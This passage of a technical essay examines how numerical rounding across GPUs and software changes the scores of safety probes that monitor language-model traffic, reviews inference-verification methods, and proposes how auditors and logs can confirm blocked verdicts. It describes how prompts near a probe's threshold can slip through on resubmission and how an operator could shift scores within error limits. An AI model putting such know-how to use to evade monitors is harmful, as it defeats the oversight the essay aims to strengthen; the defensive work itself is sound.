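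Anthropic hasn't published the α it uses in production. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a study of open models with co-authors from Anthropic, uses 0.1. That value alone would reduce the shift to 0.23σ. The researchers also found that probes of this kind often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, such as biological terms in a harmless question. They therefore trained the probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, so that one suspicious word isn't enough to trigger it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this increased the detection rate for harmful exchanges by 36% relative to earlier streaming probes.

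Assuming that noise is independent across tokens probably understates how much long averages shift. A rounding error in an early token reaches all later tokens through attention, so their scores may shift together. If the correlation between any two tokens' noise is only 0.05, the average over 1,000 tokens shifts by 0.23σ, seven times the figure in the table.

Averaging can also reduce noise without reducing flips, because it brings the scores of different texts closer together, which can put more of them near the threshold. If the differences between texts shrink as much as the noise does, the flip rate stays the same. An average that misses 99% of long attacks is no use even if it keeps the noise low.

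This averaging does not make a probe's scores reproducible if the probe reads the reply and the two runs produce different replies. Anthropic's 2026 probe reads generated text, and Claude normally samples its tokens at random, so a new run would usually give a different reply even without rounding.

### When a flip changes the outcome

In Khatri's experiment with 768 probes, an average of 0.076% of prompt verdicts changed between two configurations, or 760 per 1,000,000 prompts. If the probe decides alone, all 760 outcomes change. With a second stage, a changed verdict only means that one run sends the prompt to the larger classifier and the other doesn't.

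If the second stage would clear 95% of the 760 prompts, those 722 get through in both runs, whether or not the second stage sees them. The outcome changes for the remaining 38, which the second stage would stop if it saw them. The same reasoning applies to Google's upper threshold, but there the outcome changes only if Flash would have cleared the prompt.

Anthropic's weighted score makes a change at the first threshold even less likely to affect whether an exchange is flagged. Suppose the first threshold is −2 and the final one is 1 (the real values aren't public). For an exchange that barely reaches the second stage, the probe contributes 0.55 × −2 = −1.1 to the final score. The system then flags the exchange only if the classifier's logit exceeds (1 + 1.1)/0.45, or about 4.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 99%.

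The second stage adds variation of its own, because it is itself a language model. If it receives 55,000 of the million prompts and changes its mind on 0.1% of them, that adds 55 changed outcomes, more than the 38 from the probe. An auditor who can reproduce the probe's score exactly may therefore still get a different outcome. (The 95% and the 0.1% are invented figures.)

The effect of a small numerical shift also depends on the form of the second stage's answer. Anthropic's classifier outputs a logit, and a small shift in it moves the final score by 0.45 times as much. Google's second stage is a prompted model, and software converts its written answer into a verdict. Kramár and colleagues ran it once at temperature zero (greedy decoding) and treated the result as deterministic, although running it in a different batch can change even greedy output. A short answer has few chances to diverge,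 but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they also tested, writes at least 128 tokens of reasoning before it answers.

### Why 760 is not a forecast

The number of flips depends on how many scores lie near the threshold, so the flip rate of Khatri's probes, which classified film reviews and spam, may not hold for other tasks. It can't hold for the final verdicts of Anthropic's system, which flags only about 500 exchanges in a million. If two runs over the same million exchanges flagged 500 each and disagreed on 760, they would have only 120 flagged exchanges in common. Rounding noise of the size seen in dense models would hardly cause such a large disagreement.

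A bell curve gives a better idea of the difference between the two thresholds. Suppose the scores of all traffic follow one, and rounding typically moves a score by 1% of the curve's standard deviation:

| Share of traffic above the threshold | Above the threshold, per million | Changed verdicts, per million | Changes relative to the number above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 55,000 | about 890 | 1.6% |
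| 0.05% | 500 | about 14 | 2.8% |

The stricter threshold produces far fewer flips in total, but each alarm is more likely to be affected. Real scores probably don't follow a bell curve this far into the tail. A company could instead count the scores within, say, 0.1 logits of its own thresholds, but neither Google nor Anthropic has published such a count.

Attackers can also make flips more common than in ordinary traffic, because they keep adjusting a prompt until it gets through. Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds to randomized ones partly because an attacker can resend a prompt until a random rule lets it pass. Rounding creates a weaker version of the same opportunity. A prompt scoring just above the threshold could be flagged when traffic is light but pass when processed in a larger batch, though only if its margin is about as small as the noise.

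Retraining a probe probably changes its results much more than moving it to another server. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds on a set of public classification tasks, and the best seed's AUROC was typically 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points above the median. The best of 100 normally lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, so two seeds would typically differ by a few tenths of a point. In Khatri's experiment, changing the configuration moved AUROC by at most 0.05 points. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that auditors should first make sure they have the original probe weights.

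### What the companies say about hardware

Google's public account of its probe hardware covers the research setup, in which Kramár and colleagues computed activations on TPUs, saved them to disk and evaluated the probes on CPUs. They don't report the number format of the saved activations or compare the resulting scores with those from a live server.

Anthropic has said more about its servers, though not in connection with probes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. The company applies "strict equivalence standards" to the different versions, aiming to give users the same quality of response on each, which is a looser goal than equal probe scores.

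The postmortem describes three faults that made some of Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for a different context length. It affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another, a misconfiguration on TPU servers, occasionally gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

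The third fault came from a mismatch between number formats. Claude's TPU servers calculated token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to fp32 for speed. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009, for example, round to the same value in bf16 but remain different in fp32, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. The program then sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024.

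In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a worse bug. An approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the behavior. They switched to an exact method and moved some operations to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

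This last bug was a programming error, far more serious than rounding noise. It affected the choice of tokens, which happens after the model has computed its activations. It therefore would not have changed the score from a probe that reads only the prompt, but a probe that reads the reply would have been reading wrongly chosen tokens. Anthropic's tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

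While developing and attacking their safety classifier system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks. They recommend end-to-end tests to keep the classifiers consistent across deployment environments. They don't say which of Anthropic's three hardware platforms the shadow deployment covered, or how closely a probe's scores must match between platforms.

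## Recomputing a past score: exact match or tolerance

An auditor who recomputes an old probe score on a different GPU should expect a slightly different number. Rounding can cause a small difference, but so can running a version of the model that costs less to run, or someone altering the logged score. The auditor can either set a tolerance and accept any difference within it as rounding, or reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, so that any difference must have a cause other than rounding.

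Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from *inference verification*, which studies how customers can check that a company ran the model it advertised. The company saves some evidence while the model generates text, and a verifier later runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model. The verifier can process the finished text in a single pass, which is faster than generating it token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual gain in throughput at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model partly on untrusted computers, puts it at up to 100 times.

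### Fingerprints of activations

A full activation from Llama-3.1-8B takes 8,192 bytes per token in bf16, which is a lot to save for every reply. Activation-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, compresses it with a *random projection*:

1. The company and the verifier use a shared random seed to pick the same k directions, all at right angles to one another.
2. The company records how far its activation extends along each direction. With k = 8, this *fingerprint* is eight numbers.
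3. The verifier calculates a fingerprint from its own activation and measures the distance between the two.

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so two activations that are far apart will usually have fingerprints that are far apart too.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method with three models on H200 and A100 GPUs, using about a million tokens for each configuration. It needed as few as two tokens to distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from honest bf16 runs with an AUC above 0.999, calculated only for false-alarm rates up to 1%. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache, which is a smaller change, took about 4 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and up to 16 to 20 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

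The test required much more storage when the hardware differed. For the verifier to detect the 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, the company had to save 0.28 bytes per token if both sides used an H200, but 7.25 bytes if the company used an A100 and the verifier an H200. For the same model, switching from vLLM to the Transformers library changed the token choices about as much as using an 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers runs out of their main set of honest runs, but note that this is a judgement about which differences are acceptable. An auditor should make that judgement before looking at any disputed record.

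The fingerprint also gives a rough estimate of how far a linear probe's score should move. On average, k random directions out of n capture a share k/n of the squared length of d, the difference between the two activations. So

|d| ≈ √(n/k) × (distance between the fingerprints)

With n = 4,096, k = 8 and a distance of 0.044, |d| is about 1. In the earlier example, noise of that length typically moved the score by 0.03 logits, but by 2 logits if it pointed along the probe's weights. The distance between the fingerprints would typically be the same in both cases. A matching fingerprint is good evidence that the server ran the right model on the right text, but the auditor still has to recompute the score and compare it with the log.

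If the company saved no activations, the verifier can use the reply. The other method, Token-DiFR, replays the random numbers that the server used for sampling (greedy decoding uses none) and measures how far each token falls short of the verifier's choice. More than 98% of tokens match, so each one provides little evidence, and detecting a 4-bit model takes about 300 tokens.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves only the 128 largest entries of the last layer's activation, once every 32 tokens, because rounding changes large entries proportionally less than small ones, which are often left over when larger numbers cancel. The method stores a polynomial (in modular arithmetic) whose value at each saved position is the entry there, rather than a list of positions and values. This takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for all 32 activations.

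The verifier counts how many of the 128 entries have a different exponent (power of two). In bf16, it rejects if there are more than 38 mismatches or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs with various attention kernels had at most 28 mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos, the hardest to detect of three altered prompts, caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. There were no false alarms or misses, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing how large the honest errors were. For a model with 13 billion parameters, creating the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

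TOPLOC is less suited to detecting subtle changes. Ong and colleagues found only a small gap between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect light fine-tuning or minor prompt edits to be harder to detect than the changes they tested. The record also leaves out 3,968 of an activation's 4,096 entries, and a probe may rely on any of them.

### A limit for every operation

Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC compare a single activation for each token they check. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit for every operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication. It uses two kinds of limit.

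A *theoretical bound* follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. For a sum of n numbers x₁ to xₙ, the rounding error is at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For 4,096 numbers in fp32, this is about 0.024% of the sum of the absolute values. Real rounding errors partly cancel, and treating them as random gives a tighter bound of about 0.0015%, which holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. The formula is useless for long sums in low precision. If a chip rounded to bf16 after every addition, (n − 1)u would be about 16, and the formula requires it to be below 1. It also assumes that the hardware rounds to the nearest value, which tensor cores don't do.

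A *measured threshold* comes from running the same inputs on several types of GPU. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on GPUs including the A100, H100, RTX 6000 and RTX 4090. They recorded how much each operation's output differed between GPUs and multiplied the largest differences by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

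Yao and colleagues then simulated a dishonest company that makes small changes to many operations, each within its limit, to make the model pick a different token. On Qwen3-8B, up to 12.6% of attempts succeeded under the worst-case bound and up to 2.4% under the tighter bound. No attempts succeeded under the measured thresholds, and none of 1,000 honest runs led to a dispute.

This result is less reassuring for a probe. The failed attacks under the measured thresholds still moved the gap between two tokens by about 0.8 logits on average, and by about 2 logits when Yao and colleagues made the thresholds three times as loose. The attacks failed because the original gap was usually around 20 logits. A probe score can easily lie within 1 logit of its decision threshold. If probe scores are as easy to move as token gaps, a dishonest operator could flip many verdicts without exceeding the error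 threshold on any operation.

The record-keeping slows Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%, but a challenger has to run the whole model again to find an error. If the two sides' results differ by more than the thresholds allow, they divide the computation into parts, find the first part where they disagree, and divide that part again. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, three rounds isolate a single operation. If the claimed result for that operation lies outside the theoretical bound, that settles the dispute. Otherwise a committee reruns the operation and votes, which works only if most of its members are honest.

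### Emulating the original GPU

An auditor who no longer has the original type of GPU may be able to reproduce its arithmetic in software. *Hawkeye* describes a program that does this for NVIDIA's tensor cores on an ordinary CPU. Its developers worked out the undocumented details from test inputs. For example, to find the order of addition, they set a group of products to large values that cancel and checked whether the result had the same bits as when those products were zero. If the bits match, the chip adds up that group before adding anything else.

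The emulator matched the real hardware in every bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. The tests covered three GPU generations and both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. Running a 128-token prompt through a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 15 times as many individual multiplications. At the same speed, that would take roughly 12 minutes, which is far too slow for routine checks but acceptable for a single disputed verdict.

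Nobody has yet run a whole model this way. The emulator covers matrix multiplication, and its developers say attention will need more reverse engineering. An auditor would probably need to know more than which GPU the server used, although the developers say that is enough. A dot product of 4,096 terms spans 256 blocks of 16, and the order in which they are combined depends on the kernel. The developers tested the emulator with kernels they had written themselves, whereas an auditor would have to find out which library kernel the server used for that batch.

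Emulation is unnecessary if the server used kernels that give the same bits on every GPU, but this only helps with scores recorded after it switched to them. ReproFuse, from *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, provides such kernels for a model's linear layers.

### Integer sums and the faults that a tolerance misses

Integer sums come out the same in any order, as long as the total doesn't overflow. When a model's weights and activations are 8-bit integers, the largest product is 128 × 127 = 16,256. A 32-bit total can hold 132,104 such products, and dot products in language models usually have only several thousand.

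Kernels can still produce different results when they convert the total back to floating point. They multiply it by one scale for the activations and another for the weights, then round the result to bf16. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) compared two kernels that vLLM uses for this, CUTLASS and Triton. With ordinary scales, their outputs were bitwise identical in only 8 of the 196 linear layers of Qwen3-1.7B, and none of eight prompts produced the same text with both kernels.

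Chen then quantized the model again using only powers of two as scales. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two such as 1/8 changes only its exponent, so it needs no rounding, and the order of the two multiplications no longer matters. All 196 layers now matched. All eight prompts produced identical text with both kernels, and so did the same prompts on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

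The loss of accuracy was small. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, changed by +0.32%, −0.28% and +0.48% in the three models, and chance could explain the first two. An earlier experiment had reported a 157% increase, but almost all of that came from changing the scales without recalculating the weights to fit them.

Chen ran everything on one RTX 4090, so the results show agreement between two kernels but not between two GPUs. The argument covers only the linear layers, and the floating-point steps between them could still differ on another chip. An auditor also can't apply the method to old scores from a bf16 server, because the quantized model is a different model.

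The same study gives direct evidence against tolerance tests. Chen deliberately added five kinds of mistake to the conversion step, such as rounding twice or cutting digits off instead of rounding, and ran several checks on the results. One check allowed outputs to differ by one bf16 step, the smallest tolerance that accepts legitimate differences between kernels. Four of the five mistakes passed every check in all 4,704 tests because they never moved an output by more than one step. The checks did catch the error when the two kernels were given different inputs, which moved outputs by tens of thousands of steps.

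Errors no larger than rounding error can still be systematic. Cutting off digits always moves a number toward zero, whereas ordinary rounding raises some numbers and lowers others. Such errors may shift many probe scores in the same direction, and a tolerance applied to one score at a time won't reveal the shift.

### Proving part of a computation

A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check a computation without repeating it or having the model's weights, so proofs suit models that companies keep secret. But proofs are extremely slow to generate. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM, an earlier system, would need about 23 days to generate one for a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters.

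Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of the computation:

1. The company converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which prevents it from changing them later.
2. It runs the model, divides the computation into chunks, and commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks.
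3. Only then does a random draw select the chunks to prove.
4. The company proves those chunks, along with the ones that contain the prompt and the answer.

Lim and Yong tested this once on Llama-2-70B, using a computer with 2 terabytes of memory. They proved 5 of the 163 chunks, 3 of them chosen at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds to create and 46 seconds to check. At that rate, proving all 163 would take more than 11 hours.

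A single audit provides little protection. If one chunk is false and isn't the one with the prompt or the answer, the chance of selecting it is 3 in 161, or 1.9%. Detecting this kind of cheating with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits. The draw must also come from outside the company. Otherwise the company can keep changing its false values until the draw misses them, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2.

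The chunks in this system end where a layer adds its output to the activation, which is where many probes read. In principle, the company could add the probe's weighted sum as one more chunk and always prove it. The proof would still be about the whole-number model, which picked the same most probable token as the floating-point model at about 85% of positions in Lim and Yong's tests, so the probe score might well differ between the two. They warn that such a proof isn't evidence that the company ever ran the original model on that text.

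### What each method offers an auditor

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on a safety probe. The table shows what they could contribute, based on how they work and on the published tests.

| Method | What a successful check shows | What it requires | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-DiFR | the activation is about as close to a trusted run as rounding allows | weights, the exact text, a saved fingerprint, honest runs for comparison | 0.28 to 7.25 bytes per token for an AUC of 0.999 in Qwen3-30B-A3B |
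| TOPLOC | the largest entries of the last activation nearly match | weights, the exact text, a saved record | 258 bytes per 32 tokens |
| TAO | no operation differs by more than its limit | public weights, fp32, a challenger, sometimes an honest committee | 0.3% slower, plus a full rerun for each challenge |
| Hawkeye | the matrix multiplications match in every bit | weights, the original GPU type and probably the kernel's settings | 41 to 53 seconds per large multiplication |
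| INT8 with power-of-two scales | two kernels give the same bits in the linear layers | a server that already used this version of the model | −0.28% to +0.48% in perplexity |
| Sampled proofs | the selected chunks are correct | a whole-number model, a secure setup, an outside random draw | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 chunks |

An exact match is stronger evidence than a match within a tolerance. However, failing to match exactly is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it seems, because a different library version or batch size can change the last bit of the score. Unless the auditor has reproduced all of these conditions, a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was innocent, so the size of the difference matters too.

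### When a recomputed score confirms a verdict

Suppose a server blocked a message because its score, 0.81, was above the threshold of 0.80. An auditor runs the same text on another GPU and gets 0.79. Earlier tests on honest runs support a tolerance of 0.03. The scores differ by 0.02, so the recorded score is consistent with rounding. But the new score is below the threshold, so the auditor can't confirm that the server was right to block the message.

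A general rule follows from asking which original scores would be consistent with the recomputed one. Let r be the recomputed score, t the threshold and τ the tolerance. If rounding is the only difference, the original score was somewhere between r − τ and r + τ. That whole range is above the threshold only if r − τ > t, and below it only if r + τ < t. Therefore

the recomputed score confirms a verdict only if |r − t| > τ

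and only if the logged score is within τ of r. In the example, the range runs from 0.76 to 0.82 and includes the threshold. A server that had really calculated 0.79 and logged 0.81 would have passed the same check. Three cases with the same threshold and tolerance show the possible results:

| Logged score | Recomputed score | Difference | Distance from threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.04 | verdict confirmed |
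| 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.01 | record consistent, verdict not confirmed |
| 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.04 | record inconsistent with rounding |

Even a recomputed score of exactly 0.81 wouldn't confirm the block, because the threshold is 0.80 and the original score could have been anything from 0.78 to 0.84. With a method that reproduces every bit, including the probe's own arithmetic, the tolerance is zero and a score of 0.81 would confirm the block.

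The tolerance should be in logits rather than probability. Near 0.80, a tolerance of 0.03 in probability equals about 0.19 logits. With a threshold of 0.99, the same tolerance would make it impossible to confirm any block, because the recomputed probability would have to exceed 1.02.

Choosing the tolerance means balancing false accusations against unconfirmed verdicts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that rounding typically moves a score by 0.03 logits with a bell-shaped distribution, and that the density of scores near the threshold is 0.02 per logit. For a million honest records:

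| Tolerance in logits | Honest records outside the tolerance | Verdicts left unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 96,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.10 | about 860 | 4,000 |
| 0.15 | fewer than 1 | 6,000 |

The widest of the three tolerances makes sense here because going from 0.10 to 0.15 removes nearly all the false accusations and leaves only 2,000 more verdicts unconfirmed. Mixture-of-experts models would be harder to audit this way. When Yu and colleagues compared two engines on such a model, the log-odds of more than 1% of tokens differed by over 1 logit. If probe scores behave the same way, a tolerance wide enough to cover those differences would leave many more verdicts unconfirmed.

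Real noise may not follow a bell curve in dense models either, so the auditor should measure it by running honest texts in both configurations. If 3,000 independent texts all stay within the tolerance, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar texts would exceed it. The test texts need to resemble the disputed ones, especially in length.

Auditors with many records can also look for a shift too small to show in any single one. With typical noise of 0.03 logits, the average difference over 100 texts should be within about 0.01 logits of zero. If the logged scores average 0.03 logits higher than the recomputed ones, rounding is an unlikely explanation, even if every record is within the tolerance. The cause could be a quantized model, a faulty kernel, edited scores, or a harmless but consistent difference between the two configurations. To check for a harmless difference,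 the auditor needs the same average for the honest texts.

The practical way to confirm the few remaining verdicts is to rerun those texts on the original type of GPU with the original software and batch, where the result should match in every bit. With a tolerance of 0.15 logits, 0.6% of the records in the example would need to be rerun. A wider tolerance would not help, and a narrower one would have to be justified by new measurements.

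## Keeping a record that an auditor can use

The following case and its numbers are invented. On March 1, a user asks a company's chat service a question about pesticides. After the model has written 60 tokens of its answer, a probe reading the last of them returns a score of 1.62 logits. The threshold is 1.20, so the server withholds the answer and blocks the request. The user disputes the block on September 8, and the company hires an auditor. By then the company has replaced its A100 GPUs with H100s and updated its serving software twice.

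The auditor can't simply repeat the original computation. Whether anyone can still check the verdict depends on what the company saved in March.

### What to store

| What to store | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| IDs of every prompt token and generated token | templates and tokenizers change, and some templates insert the date |
| Hashes of the model's weights and the probe's weights | they show whether today's files are the ones the server used in March |
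| Layer and token position | a neighboring layer or token gives a vector of the same length, so the software reports no error |
| Normalization constants | the probe's weights only work with the means and standard deviations from its training |
| Threshold | the company may have recalibrated it since |
| Raw score, in logits | it is the number the auditor has to compare |
| Number format, including the TF32 setting | it largely determines how much rounding noise to expect |
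| Versions of the serving engine and its libraries | they determine the kernels and the model code |
| GPU model and number of GPUs | they affect the kernels and the reduction order |
| Batch shape | an exact repeat needs the same reduction order |

Most of these entries stay the same for millions of requests, so the company can save them once per serving configuration and give each configuration a number. For each request, it saves only that number, the score, the batch shape and the token IDs. For a request with 472 tokens, 412 of them in the prompt, the token IDs take 1,888 bytes at 4 bytes each.

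Token IDs are easy to save, but reconstructing them later is awkward. Khatri needed roughly 100,000 saved logits per position to do it at just four positions. Saving only the text isn't quite enough, because a model may write a word as two tokens when the tokenizer would encode the same word as one.

A *hash* is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different hash. A hash of the weights identifies them but can't restore them, so the company also has to keep the files (about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters in bf16) and a working copy of the software. Retraining a lost probe is a poor substitute for keeping it. Khatri cites earlier studies in which numerical differences during training changed a model about as much as a new random seed did.

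The token position can also be ambiguous. "Generated token 60" could mean the activation computed when the model processed token 60, or the one used to predict it, which was computed when the model processed token 59. Giving the position in the full list of tokens that the model processed, here number 472, removes the ambiguity.

With normalization, the probe's score is

s = w₁(x₁ − m₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(xₙ − mₙ)/σₙ + b

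where m and σ are the means and standard deviations from the training data. Khatri kept these constants fixed when moving a probe to another configuration, and the auditor should do the same. Suppose the auditor recalculates them from September's traffic, and the mean of one entry has moved by 0.2 standard deviations. If that entry's weight is 0.5, the score changes by 0.1 logits, and there are 4,095 other entries.

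A rounded probability can't replace the raw score. A logged probability of 0.9999 could come from any score between about 8.8 and 9.9 logits.

### Storing the activation as well

The company could also save the activation that the probe read. An activation with 4,096 entries takes 8,192 bytes in bf16, or about 8 gigabytes for a million requests. Saving the activations of all 472 tokens would take 3.9 megabytes per request, or 3.9 terabytes per million, about 2,000 times as much as the token IDs.

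With the saved activation, an auditor can recompute the score on an ordinary computer without running the model. Any difference from the original score would come only from the probe's arithmetic and would be tiny in fp32. Saved activations are most useful for scores near the threshold, where a rerun on another GPU can't confirm the verdict. With a tolerance of 0.15 logits and the density of scores from earlier examples, 0.6% of requests fall in that range. Saving one activation for each of those would take only about 49 megabytes per million total requests.

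However, a saved activation doesn't prove that it came from this text or this model. Suppose the true score was 1.12, below the threshold, and someone at the company wants the record to show 1.62. The smallest change to the activation that raises a linear probe's score by 0.5 is in the direction of the probe's weight vector w and has length 0.5/|w|. If w has length 2 and the activation has length 100, the change has length 0.25, or 0.25% of the activation's length. Rounding in bf16 typically moves the activation by about 1%, so an auditor who checks only the distance between the saved activation and a recomputed one wouldn't notice the edit. Recomputing the score from the stored tokens would expose it, because the result would be close to 1.12.

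The company can make later edits detectable by sending a hash of each day's records to an outside party. That doesn't stop the company from recording a false score.

Saving activations also creates a privacy risk. Anyone with the same model can run a guessed prompt and check whether it gives nearly the same activation. If the record includes an activation for every token, they could try to recover the text one token at a time by testing each possible token. Khatri's measurements suggest that this could work well in early layers. After the third layer, activations typically differed by about 0.3% of their length when two runs processed the same token, and by about 100% when they processed different ones. Activations therefore need the same protection as the conversation, and so do token IDs, which can be converted back into text.

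### Replaying the stored text

The auditor now has the records, the original weights and an H100 server. There are three plausible ways to recompute the score:

| What the auditor runs in September | Score | Difference from the logged 1.62 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words in the current chat template, with a new answer from the model | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| The stored prompt tokens, with a new answer from the model | 1.05 | 0.57 |
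| All 472 stored tokens as input, with nothing generated | 1.55 | 0.07 |

Feeding the stored answer back into the model as input lets the probe score the text that the server blocked. If the model generates the answer again instead, it may write a different one, because of random sampling or because rounding changed a token, and the probe then scores that answer. The resulting large differences in score could make an honest company look as if it had altered its log.

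If tests on honest records support a tolerance of 0.15 logits, the score of 1.55 agrees with the log. It is also 0.35 above the threshold, so it confirms the verdict. But a probe can wrongly flag a harmless question about pesticides on both servers, so someone still has to read the exchange to determine whether the block was justified.

The replay is unlikely to match the original run bit for bit. The auditor processes all 472 tokens in a single pass, on a different GPU with newer software, while the March server generated the answer one token at a time in changing batches.

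To reproduce the score bit for bit, the auditor would need an A100 and the March software. They would also have to feed in the stored answer one token at a time, with the original batch shape at each step. In a dense model, dummy tokens could probably replace the other users' messages, because the reduction order usually depends on the batch's shape, not its contents. In a mixture-of-experts model, the contents matter more because they determine how many tokens each expert processes. If the server uses batch-invariant kernels, the other requests don't affect the score, but the auditor still needs the same hardware and software.

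### Testing a new configuration before release

The company could have measured the effect of the new GPUs before it switched. The test runs the same stored tokens through the old and new configurations and compares the scores:

1. Check that both configurations received identical token IDs.
2. Count the scores that are NaN or infinite. A single one is a reason to stop.
3. Count the verdict flips in each direction separately.
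4. Record the largest change in any score.
5. Compare the flip rate with the rate caused by retraining the probe with a different random seed.

The choice of examples matters because flips are rare. In the earlier example, rounding changed 500 verdicts in a million, and practically all of them came from the 0.4% of requests within 0.1 logits of the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 requests would probably contain no flips. A sample of 1,000 from that narrow band would contain about 125, which gives an overall rate of

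0.4% × 125/1,000 = 0.05%

with a standard error of about 0.004 percentage points. Without the factor of 0.4%, the company would report a flip rate of 12.5%, which is 250 times too high.

The test set should also include a few thousand random requests to catch problems that affect scores far from the threshold. If rounding typically moves a score by 0.03 logits, the largest shift among 3,000 requests should be about 0.1. A shift of 2 logits in a dense model suggests a wrong layer, a missing normalization or a changed prompt.

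The direction of the flips reveals smaller systematic errors. If the company samples equally from both sides of the threshold, 125 flips caused by rounding might split 70 to 55. A split of 100 to 25 would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that most scores had moved in the same direction.

The requests should cover the range of lengths and batch sizes that the server handles. In tests of LayerCast, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* found that an A100 and an H100 gave identical bits for three of seven matrix multiplications, apparently because the library happened to choose the same kernels. A perfect match on a few prompts can likewise be a coincidence.

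For the retraining baseline, the company trains the probe perhaps ten times with different seeds, sets each threshold the same way, and counts how often two of the probes disagree. If they disagree on 1% of requests, a flip rate of 0.05% from new GPUs hardly affects how well the filter works. The baseline won't settle a dispute over an individual user's blocked request, though, because one particular probe made that decision.

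### How many examples are enough

A company may want to claim that a new configuration changes fewer than 0.1% of verdicts. The chance of seeing no flips in n independent requests is again (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.001:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So about 3,000 requests with no flips are enough. They have to be a random sample of real traffic, and ten turns of one conversation don't count as ten independent requests. If the company allows one flip, it needs about 4,700 requests, and if it allows two, it needs about 6,300. It has to choose the number in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding requests until the test passes.

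A configuration that meets the limit can easily fail the zero-flip test. If its true flip rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no flips in 3,000 requests is only 22%. The test suits changes that should almost never cause a flip, such as a switch between two fp32 servers. For bf16, the company learns more from the sample near the threshold. A 0.1% limit may also be unrealistic for bf16, since changing the batch size alone flipped 0.14% of prompt verdicts in Khatri's experiment.

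### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has record-keeping rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's examples are AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A chat service doesn't become high-risk just because it screens messages with a probe. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for the regulated products.

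*Article 12*, the record-keeping rule as published online by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must give "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, and help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention scores, number formats or hardware, or require that anyone be able to replay a decision.

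According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), logs usually contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that these are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This supports recording who reviewed a block, but not recording the batch shape.

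The minimum storage period could be too short for the pesticide case, even if the service were high-risk. *Article 19* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes the same minimum for *deployers*, the organizations that use a system. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the March 1 record a week before the complaint.

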